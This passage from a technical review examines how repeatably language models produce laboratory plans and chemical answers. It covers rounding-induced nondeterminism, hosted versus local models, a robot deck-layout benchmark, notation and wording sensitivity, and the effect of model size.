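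Independence is only an approximation, because the model writes each step based on the steps before it. The 67 percent still holds if 0.98 is the chance that a step matches *given that every earlier step has matched*. The assumption fails for the steps after the first mismatch. If steps were independent, plans that differ from the earlier run would differ in only 1.2 steps on average. A real plan that starts from a different stock concentration could differ in many more.

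Researchers are more likely to know the overall share of steps that match across many runs, but that share does not determine how many whole plans match. If each of 20 steps matches in 98 percent of runs, between 60 and 98 percent of whole plans could match. The figure is 60 percent if every mismatch falls in a different run, because 20 steps with a 2 percent mismatch rate then affect 40 percent of runs. It is 98 percent if all the mismatches fall in the same 2 percent of runs. Early choices that affect later steps tend to concentrate mismatches in the same runs. For the same share of matching steps, then, plans with strongly linked steps will match completely more often, but the ones that don't match will differ in more places.

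### Differences that remain at a sampling temperature of zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so it should produce the same text every time. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers.

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 to 1010. A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and the graphics chips (GPUs) that run it split long sums into parts differently depending on the circumstances.

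The resulting errors are tiny, and they change the text only when two tokens have almost the same probability. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that received the same question on two hardware setups. In one, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding therefore chose different words, and the two answers continued from different text.

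*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS paper, tested four small models on mathematics and programming problems. Each model ran on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The paper also compared number formats. BF16, a common format for running language models, holds between two and three significant decimal digits, while FP32 holds about seven.

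For one small reasoning model, over 90 percent of answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. On a 30-problem competition test, the standard deviation of that model's accuracy across setups was about 9 percentage points in BF16, or roughly three problems, and zero in FP32. The standard deviation of its answer length was about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for a model of similar size without reasoning training. Part of that gap comes from the test's token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. Still, a model that reasons at length before writing a procedure has many opportunities to diverge before the first step.

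Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to parallel processing, in which many parts of a chip work at once and may finish in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputes this explanation. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times produces exactly the same result each time, despite its parallel processing. According to the company, the main cause is changes in batch size, the number of user requests a server processes together, which affects how the software splits up the sums. A chemist's plan can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues also fit this account, since they varied the batch size and the hardware rather than repeating a run under identical conditions.

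To test the explanation, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model with freely available weights, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a sampling temperature of zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

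That result is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation on this server. But the replacement software is slower, which gives providers a reason not to use it. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the best version of the replacement took 42.

Even when the batch size is controlled, the results of the company's method still depend on the type of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). That paper describes a system that restricts all the arithmetic to one standardised operation, so that different types of GPU produce the same result. Results also depend on the number format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes an adjustment that requires little computation and reduces the differences between formats, but does not guarantee identical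 text.

### Hosted and local models

Most people use models that run on a provider's servers, where they cannot see the batch size, the type of GPU or the number format. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (Rover, Siqueira and colleagues, 2026) compared such hosted models with models on a local computer. The models summarised scientific abstracts in three sentences or extracted five pieces of information from them, usually five times per abstract. The table shows how often repeated answers matched exactly at a sampling temperature of zero.

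| Model | Where it ran | Extraction | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Local | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Local | 98.7% | 94.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Local | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | Hosted | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4 | Hosted | 44.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hosted | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar | Hosted | 10.0% | 1.0% |

*Same Prompt, Different Answer* puts the overall rate at 22.1 percent for hosted models and 95.6 percent for local ones. Where possible, the researchers also fixed the *seed*, the starting value for the software's random numbers. Anthropic's service had no seed option, and OpenAI describes results from its seed option as only "mostly deterministic". Perplexity Sonar searches the web for each request, so its source material may also have differed between requests.

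The comparison does not isolate the effect of hosting, because the hosted and local models are also different models. Rover and colleagues therefore also ran LLaMA 3 8B through Together AI, a cloud company, and compared it with the local copy. In later experiments on programming problems, the cloud copy and the three local models all had match rates between 92 and 100 percent. Cloud hosting alone therefore does not explain the low rates. The researchers attribute them to the complexity of the large providers' systems, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot run GPT-4 or Claude on their own hardware to check.

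Many of the mismatches were only in wording. The answers were more than 97 percent alike by BERTScore, a similarity score based on embeddings. But when Rover and colleagues had another model judge ten disagreements about studies of air pollution and health, without telling it where they came from, it classed five as real contradictions, three as equivalent and two as ambiguous. Ten selected cases cannot show how common contradictions are, but they show that contradictions can occur despite a high similarity score.

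Neither this study nor the one by Cui and Alexander tested laboratory procedures. The rounding errors affect any text a model writes, but the rates may differ for procedures. A full procedure has more places to diverge than a three-sentence summary because it is longer, but many of the divergences would be harmless changes of wording.

### Changes to the model and its surroundings

A provider can also update a model without changing its name, so Kumar and colleagues recommend that researchers record the exact model identifier or version date, along with the prompts and any system instructions. In the experiments by Rover and colleagues, requests to OpenAI specified only "gpt-4", and the response listed the version as "gpt-4-0613". Their requests to Anthropic specified a dated version.

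A model update can shift all the answers at once, whereas random sampling scatters them. For example, a model might give an acid volume of 55.6 mL in all ten runs in March and 54.1 mL in all ten runs in April, because the new version assumes a stronger stock. Each set looks stable, and only a comparison between the months reveals the change. Comparing runs from before and after an update is therefore not a test of repeatability.

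A laboratory that buys access through an unofficial reseller may also not know which model it is using. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigates such services, which claim to offer models like GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to people who cannot easily get official access.

Models that search for information can also produce different plans because their searches return different results. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that plans how to analyse physics experiments. The researchers generated its research plan 30 times from the same document and recorded how often each candidate explanation and method of analysis appeared. The agent found different papers in different runs, which may have contributed to the differences between plans. Plans from Claude Fable generally listed more options than plans from Claude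 Sonnet, another Anthropic model, but rarely included one that none of Sonnet's plans mentioned. Two plans can therefore differ without disagreeing if one is more complete than the other.

If the agent also carries out its plan, the equipment and materials may behave differently each time. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) separates this *environmental uncertainty* from the uncertainty in the model's own sampling. In one of its block-stacking tests, every action had a 20 percent chance of failing, and several planning methods performed much worse. To study the model's share of the variation, researchers need to hold the environment constant, which is difficult with real chemicals. In *ChemWorld*, Qiu, Li and Wang (2026) offer a simulated laboratory that can repeat a sequence of operations exactly, including the random measurement noise. They have not yet used it to compare agents.

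### Fifty runs of the same robot task

Tahara-Arai, Inagaki and colleagues (2026) reported one of the few direct measurements of repeatability on a laboratory task in *Constraint-aware labware layout generation from natural language for heterogeneous laboratory robots* (*Digital Discovery*). The task was to decide where to put containers on the deck of an Opentrons OT-2, a pipetting robot with 11 numbered deck positions. The robot had to mix two colours of water in different proportions, and the containers for the two colours could not be next to each other, even diagonally.

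The program Labware-Layout Planner divides this work into three stages. A language model reads the procedure and lists the necessary containers, but does not choose their positions. An ordinary search program then looks for positions where each container can go, and another program discards any layout that breaks a rule about which containers may be neighbours.

GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 each produced layouts both alone and as part of the planner. Each of these four conditions had 50 runs with identical input. An automatic check covered container names, position numbers, pipette tip type and the rule about neighbours. The last two columns of the table give pass^k and outcome consistency, calculated from the results with the formulas in the previous section.

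| Condition | Valid layouts in 50 runs | Distinct valid layouts | pass^2 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 26 | 14 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o with planner | 34 | 17 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 50 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 with planner | 50 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o alone succeeded in 52 percent of runs, so two layouts in a row would both be valid about 27 percent of the time (0.52 × 0.52). All 24 of its failures put the two colours next to each other. With the planner, the 16 failures occurred because the model's list of containers was not in a format that the next program could read. Whenever the list was readable, the layout was valid. An unreadable list is safer for a laboratory than an invalid layout, because it stops the process before anyone sets up the robot, whereas an invalid layout looks like a finished answer.

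The improvement from 26 to 34 valid layouts may be due to chance. If the two true success rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The change in the type of failure is much clearer.

GPT-5.4 succeeded every time with or without the planner, but it produced 11 different layouts alone and only two with the planner. A success rate or an outcome consistency of 1 does not reflect that variety. GPT-4o showed no similar drop in variety, with 14 distinct layouts among 26 valid ones alone and 17 among 34 with the planner. This is probably because GPT-4o's lists of containers varied more, and the search program, despite its fixed rules, arrived at different layouts from different lists.

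All 11 layouts were valid, so the variety is harmless as long as everyone works from the same layout. It becomes a problem if a person sets up the deck from one run while the robot follows instructions from another. Tahara-Arai and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in a different experiment, where a language model received a valid layout but wrote robot code for another one.

The benchmark covers a single simple task, and even 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent. The same researchers tested the planner with an older model, o1-preview, on two complete workflows, running each ten times. For the coloured water, the model listed the containers correctly in nine trials. For preparing samples for qPCR, a technique that copies and measures DNA, it did so in five, and only one trial produced robot code that passed a simulation. The qPCR procedure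 has many more containers and reagents, so there were more places for a run to go wrong. In the five trials that failed at the first stage, repeated attempts at correction had also used up the limit on how much text the model could process at once. In the other four, the code used container names that the robot's software did not recognise.

A more recent study, *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026), tested an agent on reading procedures rather than writing them. The agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, analysed 20 DNA sequencing protocols three times each. The researchers measured its accuracy with F1, a score that falls both when the agent misses correct items and when it reports wrong ones. They also recorded the gap between the best and worst scores for each protocol. The average across all protocols stayed broadly the same from one round to the next,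 but scores for individual protocols varied.

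## How wording and chemical notation change the answer

The experiments described so far repeated one request word for word, but two chemists who want the same solution rarely word their requests the same way. One may write "sulfuric acid" and the other H₂SO₄, or one may start with the volume and the other with the concentration. Rewording a request without changing its meaning tests a model's input robustness. Researchers can't choose the new wording at random, because some small changes should produce a different plan.

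### Changes that should and should not matter

The table lists seven ways to change the request "Make 1 litre of 1 M sulfuric acid from an 18 M stock, using a measuring cylinder."

| Change to the request | What should happen to the plan |
|---|---|
| "Prepare" instead of "make" | Nothing |
| Stock strength before volume | Nothing |
| H₂SO₄ instead of "sulfuric acid" | Nothing |
| 1000 mL instead of 1 litre | Nothing |
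| Half a litre instead of 1 litre | Acid falls to 27.8 mL, and the starting water falls too |
| A 2 M stock instead of 18 M | Acid rises to 500 mL, and the starting water falls below 500 mL |
| A 10 mL pipette instead of a measuring cylinder | Same volumes, but six transfers of acid |

A good planner changes its plan when the scale, starting material or equipment changes, but not when only the wording or notation does. One change may affect several parts of the plan. For example, with a 2 M stock, a plan that raised the acid to 500 mL but kept the usual 700 mL of starting water would produce 1.2 litres of solution at about 0.83 M.

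A test of robustness needs both rewordings that should leave the plan unchanged and changes to the task, such as a different volume, that should alter it. A program that printed the same one-litre dilution plan for every request would be unaffected by rewording, but its plan would be wrong for any other volume.

Some rewordings look like paraphrases but remove information the model needs. If "concentrated sulfuric acid" replaces "an 18 M stock", the prompt no longer specifies the exact concentration, so the required volume of acid is also uncertain. Test writers have to check each paraphrase for such gaps.

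### Ethanol in two notations

Chemists have several ways to write a molecule as text. An IUPAC name follows the naming rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. In "ethanol", *eth* stands for two carbon atoms, *an* for single bonds between them and *ol* for an oxygen-hydrogen group. SMILES, short for "simplified molecular input line entry system", lists the atoms in the order they connect and usually leaves out the hydrogens. Ethanol is written CCO, for two carbons followed by an oxygen.

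Ethanol, written CCO, can also be written from the other end as OCC. COC, with the oxygen in the middle, is dimethyl ether, a flammable gas. Both strings are two single-character edits from CCO, so edit distance cannot show which one is a different substance. The same problem arose with the order of steps in the acid plans in the earlier section.

The same reaction also requires a different text change in each notation. In an example from *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations* (Yan, Chen and Cho, 2025), sodium borohydride converts a ketone into an alcohol, with ethanol in the mixture. In SMILES, the correct answer is the starting molecule with one character removed, so that C(=O) becomes C(O). In the IUPAC name, the ending "-one" becomes "-ol". A language model has to learn both patterns from its training text, and it may not connect them as a chemist would.

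### The same reaction, two answers

To find out whether models make that connection, Yan and colleagues gave them 300 reactions and asked for the product, once with the ingredients in SMILES and once with IUPAC names. The models included GPT-4o, o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3 Opus. *Consistency* was the share of cases in which both versions led to the same answer. The researchers then subtracted the agreement they would expect by chance:

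adjusted consistency = observed consistency − Σ p(y)²

Here p(y) is the share of answers equal to y. The correction is very small for reaction products, because so many molecules are possible, but large for yes-or-no questions. One model in the study gave matching answers for 100 percent of molecules in a toxicity test, but its adjusted consistency was 14.1 percent. Nearly all the molecules had the same label, so two sets of unrelated guesses would have matched about 86 percent of the time.

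For reaction products, adjusted consistency was between 0 and 1 percent for every model. Most did better with IUPAC names, probably because names are more common than SMILES in their training text. One model, trained on chemistry tasks in SMILES, did much better with SMILES and gained nothing with names. When asked only to translate between the notations, o3-mini succeeded 0.3 percent of the time.

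The figure of 1 percent partly reflects how poorly these models did the task, since correct answers always agree but wrong ones can differ in many ways. A model that was right 95 percent of the time in each notation would give matching answers at least 90 percent of the time, even if its errors never overlapped. Yan and colleagues therefore also measured *false consistency*, which is how often the two answers agreed when both were wrong.

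### A penalty for disagreement

They then tried to remove the inconsistency by training three small models, GPT-2, Mistral 7B and CodeT5, on reactions written in both notations. In some versions, they added a penalty for giving different answers to the two forms of the same question.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y when the input is in SMILES, and Q(y) the probability when the input is an IUPAC name. Then

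D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) ÷ Q(y))

This gives a different result if P and Q change places. The symmetric version adds the two directions:

penalty = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P)

Suppose a reaction has two possible products, A and B, and A is correct. With natural logarithms, the penalty is as follows.

| Probability of A from SMILES | Probability of A from IUPAC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
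| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the last row, the model gives the wrong product nine times out of ten in both notations and incurs no penalty. Only the ordinary part of the training rewards correct answers. Real answers are long strings of tokens, and there are too many possible strings to sum over, so Yan and colleagues estimated the penalty from samples.

In the 300 test reactions, 46 pairs of answers that disagreed without the penalty matched when it was added, and six pairs that had matched no longer did. In 24 of the 46, the reaction required substantial changes to the structure, and the model often went from two different wrong answers to the same wrong answer in both notations. The penalty helped more when the model had the right product in one notation and a small error in the other, such as a carbon in place of a nitrogen.

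Accuracy mostly stayed the same. On a test about the side effects of drugs, GPT-2's unadjusted consistency rose from 61.3 to 77.7 percent. Its accuracy stayed at 55.7 percent with SMILES and rose from 62.0 to 65.7 percent with names. There were exceptions, such as Mistral, whose accuracy with SMILES rose from 68.3 to 84.1 percent on a test of whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain.

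Yan and colleagues conclude that consistency and accuracy are "orthogonal", meaning that improving one need not improve the other. Their direct evidence comes from small GPT-2 models that differed only in the random seed used in training. Across these models, false consistency and accuracy were almost uncorrelated. This does not show that consistency and accuracy are unrelated in general, because both accuracy and overall consistency rose substantially when the researchers increased the training data from about 80,000 reactions to nearly a million.

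### Four wordings of the same question

Those general models date from 2025 or earlier. The best evidence on newer ones comes from *ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that varies the wording as well as the notation. Its 4,484 examples cover eight families of tasks: describing a structure, classifying molecules, designing them, answering analytical questions, estimating physical properties, calculating, predicting reactions and comparing molecules.

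The researchers had GPT-5 Pro write ten versions of the instructions for most tasks, checked by hand that each version kept the same goal, inputs and expected output, and used four. For some tasks, they combined each of the four wordings once with SMILES and once with IUPAC names, making eight conditions. They tested 23 models, including older general models such as Llama 2, chemistry models such as ChemDFM-R, and recent commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 5.

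The table shows some of the widest gaps between the best and worst wordings. In the ClinTox test, a model must say whether a drug failed clinical trials because it was toxic.

| Model | Task | Accuracy with worst wording | Accuracy with best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | ClinTox | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Falcon | ClinTox | 9.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | ClinTox | 23.6% | 89.9% |
| Falcon | Balancing equations | 40.0% | 91.0% |

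GPT-5.6 Luna got 35 of the 148 ClinTox molecules right with one wording and 133 with another, so its answers must have changed for at least 98 molecules.

Llama 3's two extreme scores are those a model would get by answering "yes" for every molecule and "no" for every molecule. One wording probably made it answer mostly "yes" and another mostly "no", with little influence from the chemistry.

Other models seem to have given one answer throughout, whatever the wording. The scores below did not change at all across the four versions.

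| Test | ChemLLM and Gemma 2 | Galactica and DeepSeek-R1-Direct |
|---|---|---|
| BACE (blocks an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease) | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| BBBP (passes from the blood into the brain) | 23.0% | 77.0% |
| ClinTox | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| HIV (blocks the virus) | 70.0% | 30.0% |

The columns add up to 100 percent in every row, as they would if one pair of models always answered "no" and the other pair always answered "yes". These models are perfectly stable by the benchmark's measure of spread, but they may be giving the same answer whatever the question, like the program that prints one dilution plan for every request.

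The ClinTox wordings may also differ in meaning. One question is whether a compound failed trials "due to toxicity", and another is whether it "exhibits clinical trial toxicity". Many successful drugs have some toxic effects in trials, so a careful reader could answer the two differently. Wording also affected results on balancing chemical equations, a task without this ambiguity, but the size of the effect varied greatly between recent models. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 74.5 percent on that task with a standard deviation of 20.3 points across wordings, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 87.5 percent with a standard deviation of 4.3.

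Notation also affected accuracy, but neither IUPAC names nor SMILES was consistently better. IUPAC names raised Mistral's accuracy at counting rings by 16.3 points, whereas SMILES raised Llama 2's accuracy at comparing molecules by 13.3 points. When translating names to SMILES, GPT-5.6 Luna produced the right structure 15.8 percent of the time and ChemDFM-R 77.7 percent. In a separate study with different molecules, o3-mini did so only 0.3 percent of the time.

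Inae and colleagues report "consistency" as the spread of accuracy, not the share of matching answers, so their results don't show how much that share has changed in newer models from the 1 percent in the older study. The spread can be small even when answers differ. If a model answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly under each of two wordings, its answers could still differ on up to 20 percent of the questions.

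The test conditions may have lowered some models' scores. Models that reason before answering had only 256 tokens for the whole response, and the others had 128. Claude Sonnet 5's typical error in calculating molecular weights was nearly as large as the weights themselves. Because it succeeded at balancing equations, truncated or misread answers are a more likely cause than incorrect atomic masses. The benchmark is good evidence that wording can change a chemical answer, but weaker evidence of how often it does so when a model has enough tokens to reason.

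### Separating wording from chance

A model can also answer two wordings differently because it samples tokens at random. To separate this effect from that of the wording, researchers need to run each wording several times and compare how often answers agree within a wording with how often they agree between wordings.

Suppose that wording 1 produces an acid volume of 55.6 mL in 90 percent of runs and 54.1 mL in the rest, while wording 2 produces each volume half the time. Two runs of wording 1 agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two runs of wording 2 agree with a probability of 0.50, so the average for runs of the same wording is 0.66. A run of wording 1 agrees with a run of wording 2 with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50. The effect of wording is the difference between these two figures, 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16. It would be zero if each wording produced 55.6 mL at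 the same rate as the other, however much the answers varied between runs.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made this comparison for general writing. They paraphrased 30 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", and collected answers from 42 models, 20 at a time. The average similarity, measured with embeddings, was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different paraphrases.

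How much a drop of 0.04 matters depends on the baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11. In a critique of that study, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They found that even when answers to the same request expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. If 0.70 to 0.72 is the baseline, paraphrasing removed roughly a third of the similarity above it. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different sets of requests.

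### How a changed step disappears in a high score

Because of the same floor, two procedures can score as very similar even though one contains a dangerous change. They share most of their substances and actions, like the two instructions for adding acid in the earlier section.

A simplified calculation shows why one critical step has less effect on the similarity score as a procedure gets longer. It assumes that a procedure's embedding is the sum of one vector per step, and that these vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other. Two 12-step procedures that differ completely in one step then have a similarity of 11/12, or 0.92. For 20 steps, it is 0.95. Two procedures with the same steps in a different order have a similarity of exactly 1, although real embeddings do respond to order to some extent.

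Two answers can have a high similarity score and still state conflicting facts. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, two descriptions of a racing car, the Nissan R390, had a similarity of 0.855, above the average for repeated answers to the same wording. One description gave the car a 2.6-litre six-cylinder engine and the other a 3.5-litre eight-cylinder engine. In a laboratory procedure, the equivalent would be two fluent plans with different reagents.

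A prompt's wording can also change a score without changing the ideas in the answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in the style of a poet who avoids clichés, a measure of embedding spread rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. This is another reason to check amounts, reagents and critical steps directly.

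### From single answers to whole procedures

None of these experiments required a model to produce a laboratory procedure. Yan and colleagues tested single answers, such as one product or one property. Inae and colleagues also tested mostly short answers, and state that their benchmark does not cover laboratory work or long experimental workflows. The similarity figures of 0.821 and 0.781 come from longer texts outside chemistry. The 50 repeated runs of the robot task in the previous section covered part of a real procedure, but they all used the same input.

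The results for single answers still matter, because a procedure contains many such answers. For example, a chemist multiplies a solid's molar mass by 0.1 to weigh out 0.1 mol. If a model misreads a SMILES string and gets the molar mass wrong by 12 percent, the amount in the flask will also be wrong by 12 percent. These benchmarks do not test whether rewording also changes the order of steps or makes a model leave out a precaution.

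A direct test of the dilution task would take only 60 runs. A laboratory could run each of four equivalent wordings ten times, then add ten runs that ask for half a litre and ten that start from a 2 M stock. All 40 plans for the original task should call for 55.6 mL of acid, the half-litre plans for 27.8 mL, and the 2 M plans for 500 mL. All 60 plans should add the water before the acid.

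## Whether larger models plan more consistently than small ones

A larger language model has more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It usually makes fewer mistakes than a small one, but there are two conflicting expectations about how much its plans vary.

Larger models might plan more consistently because they are more certain. If a larger model gives a probability of 99 percent to putting water in the flask first and a small model gives 70 percent, two runs of the larger model will agree on this point 98 percent of the time, and two runs of the small one 58 percent. But larger models might also plan less consistently because they can produce more of the sound orders for a procedure. The acid dilution has 12. A small model that has learned only one would repeat it every time, whereas a larger model that used all 12 equally often would write the same order twice in only one of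 every 12 pairs of runs, even though all its plans were sound.

A model's certainty about the answer and the number of routes it knows can both affect how consistently it plans. Certainty should matter most where there is one right answer, such as the acid volume, and the number of known routes should matter most where many are equally good.

### Fifteen models on web research and airline bookings

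The main evidence that small models can be as stable as large ones comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated airline customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero where they could and ran reasoning models on their providers' default settings.

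Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Larger models were still more reliable overall on average, because they generally did better on calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate), robustness to rewording and technical faults, and safety.

The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs differ. They did not count valid routes to test this. The suggestion also explains only some of their measures, because having several correct routes would make the actions less alike but would not lower outcome consistency, which records only success or failure.

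Agents also chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order more, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". In a laboratory, this would mean plans that contain all the right steps in different orders. The dilution plan PWACFL has five pairs of neighbouring steps. Swapping protective equipment with water, or filling with labelling, does no harm. Swapping any of the other three pairs is an error, because it puts acid before water, cooling before acid, or filling before cooling. Checking only that each plan contains all six steps would miss these errors.

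However, part of this pattern comes from the measures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, used for the choice of actions, is never larger than the normalised edit distance, used for their order. A plan that omits only the labelling step scores 0.91 for choice and 0.83 for order, although the remaining steps are in the original sequence. Kendall's tau, which covers only the steps that two plans share, would show more clearly how much the order varies.

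Yagubyan found the sequence of actions fairly stable and the details less stable. The office tasks in that experiment took only about two or three actions each, so few orders were possible. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini had an average similarity of 0.92 for sequences and 0.81 for details, compared with 0.91 and 0.69 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini was slightly ahead of GPT-4o on both measures. The margins of error overlap, so these results show no clear advantage for either size. Vague requests made a larger difference than model size, with a similarity of details of 0.52 for deliberately vague tasks and 0.72 for the rest.

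### Success rate and variability

A model's success rate explains part of how much its results vary. Rewriting the variance behind outcome consistency shows why it peaks when the success rate p is one half:

p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

The squared term is never negative, and it is zero only at one half. The variance, p(1 − p), equals p − p², the difference between the chance of succeeding once and the chance of succeeding twice in a row. For five runs, the difference is p − p⁵. Its slope, 1 − 5p⁴, is zero when p is about 0.67, so the gap is widest at a somewhat higher success rate than the one half for two runs.

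| Success rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance of five successes | Gap p − p⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | below 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for computer programming in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*. They gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and tested each answer automatically. Each model attempted every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a shorter one, for 16,000 attempts in total. The sampling temperature was 0.3 for all models except o4-mini, which has no such setting. The table shows results for six of the models with the detailed prompt.

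| Model | Average success | Problems solved in all five runs | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 75.0% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.2% | 53.0% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 47.5% | 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.4% | 50.0% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36.0% | 17.8 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32.0% | 2.4 |

The gap was largest for models with mid-range success rates, as the formula predicts, but it also differed between models with similar success rates. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was less than half that of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

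The reason is that a model's chance of success varies from problem to problem. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 53.8 percent chance on every problem, it would solve only 4.5 percent of them five times in a row, not 36 percent. Over many tasks,

average of p(1 − p) = p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)

where p̄ is the average success rate and Var(p) is the variance of the success rates across tasks. The more a model's tasks divide into ones it always solves and ones it never solves, the less its results change from run to run.

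Dividing the average variance by p̄(1 − p̄) gives the share of the variation in results that comes from repeating the same problem. That share was about 4 percent for Qwen-Turbo and 28 percent for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro had half the average variance of Gemini 2.5 Flash because its success rate was higher.

### Are small models stable because they fail?

Qwen-Turbo, a lightweight model, had the most stable results of the 16. It solved 32 problems in all five runs. On the other 68, it succeeded in only 12 of 340 attempts, so it must have failed at least 56 problems every time. Each of those problems receives the highest possible score for outcome consistency. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes the same effect in agents that answer questions by searching for information. On hard questions, models took much the same actions from run to run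 in 61 cases, and 52 of those ended in a wrong answer.

The coding study includes four pairs of models, each with a large and a small model from the same company. The table gives the average variance of their results, multiplied by 100.

| Larger and smaller model | Detailed prompt | Shorter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 4.36 and 3.28 | 4.08 and 4.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.36 and 2.40 | 1.68 and 2.00 |
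| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.36 and 5.28 | 3.92 and 5.44 |
| Qwen-Max and Qwen-Turbo | 2.24 and 0.88 | 2.24 and 1.04 |

The smaller model varied less than the larger one in three of the four pairs with the detailed prompt, but in only one with the shorter prompt. Because the effect of size reversed when the instructions got shorter, it is a weak basis for choosing a model.

The clearest evidence that small models are less consistent comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models the same general-knowledge questions ten times and counted an answer as stable if at least nine of the ten matched. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B Instruct (8 billion parameters) gave stable answers to 79 percent of the questions, and Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion) to 98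 percent. At a temperature of 1, the figures were 50 and 94 percent.

Higher accuracy does not fully explain the difference. Mixtral 8x7B, another of the larger models, was right 70 percent of the time, not far above the small Llama model's 64.5 percent, yet 99 percent of Mixtral's answers were stable. The larger models were also stable when wrong. Mixtral gave a stable wrong answer to 29 percent of the questions, compared with 22 percent for the small Llama model.

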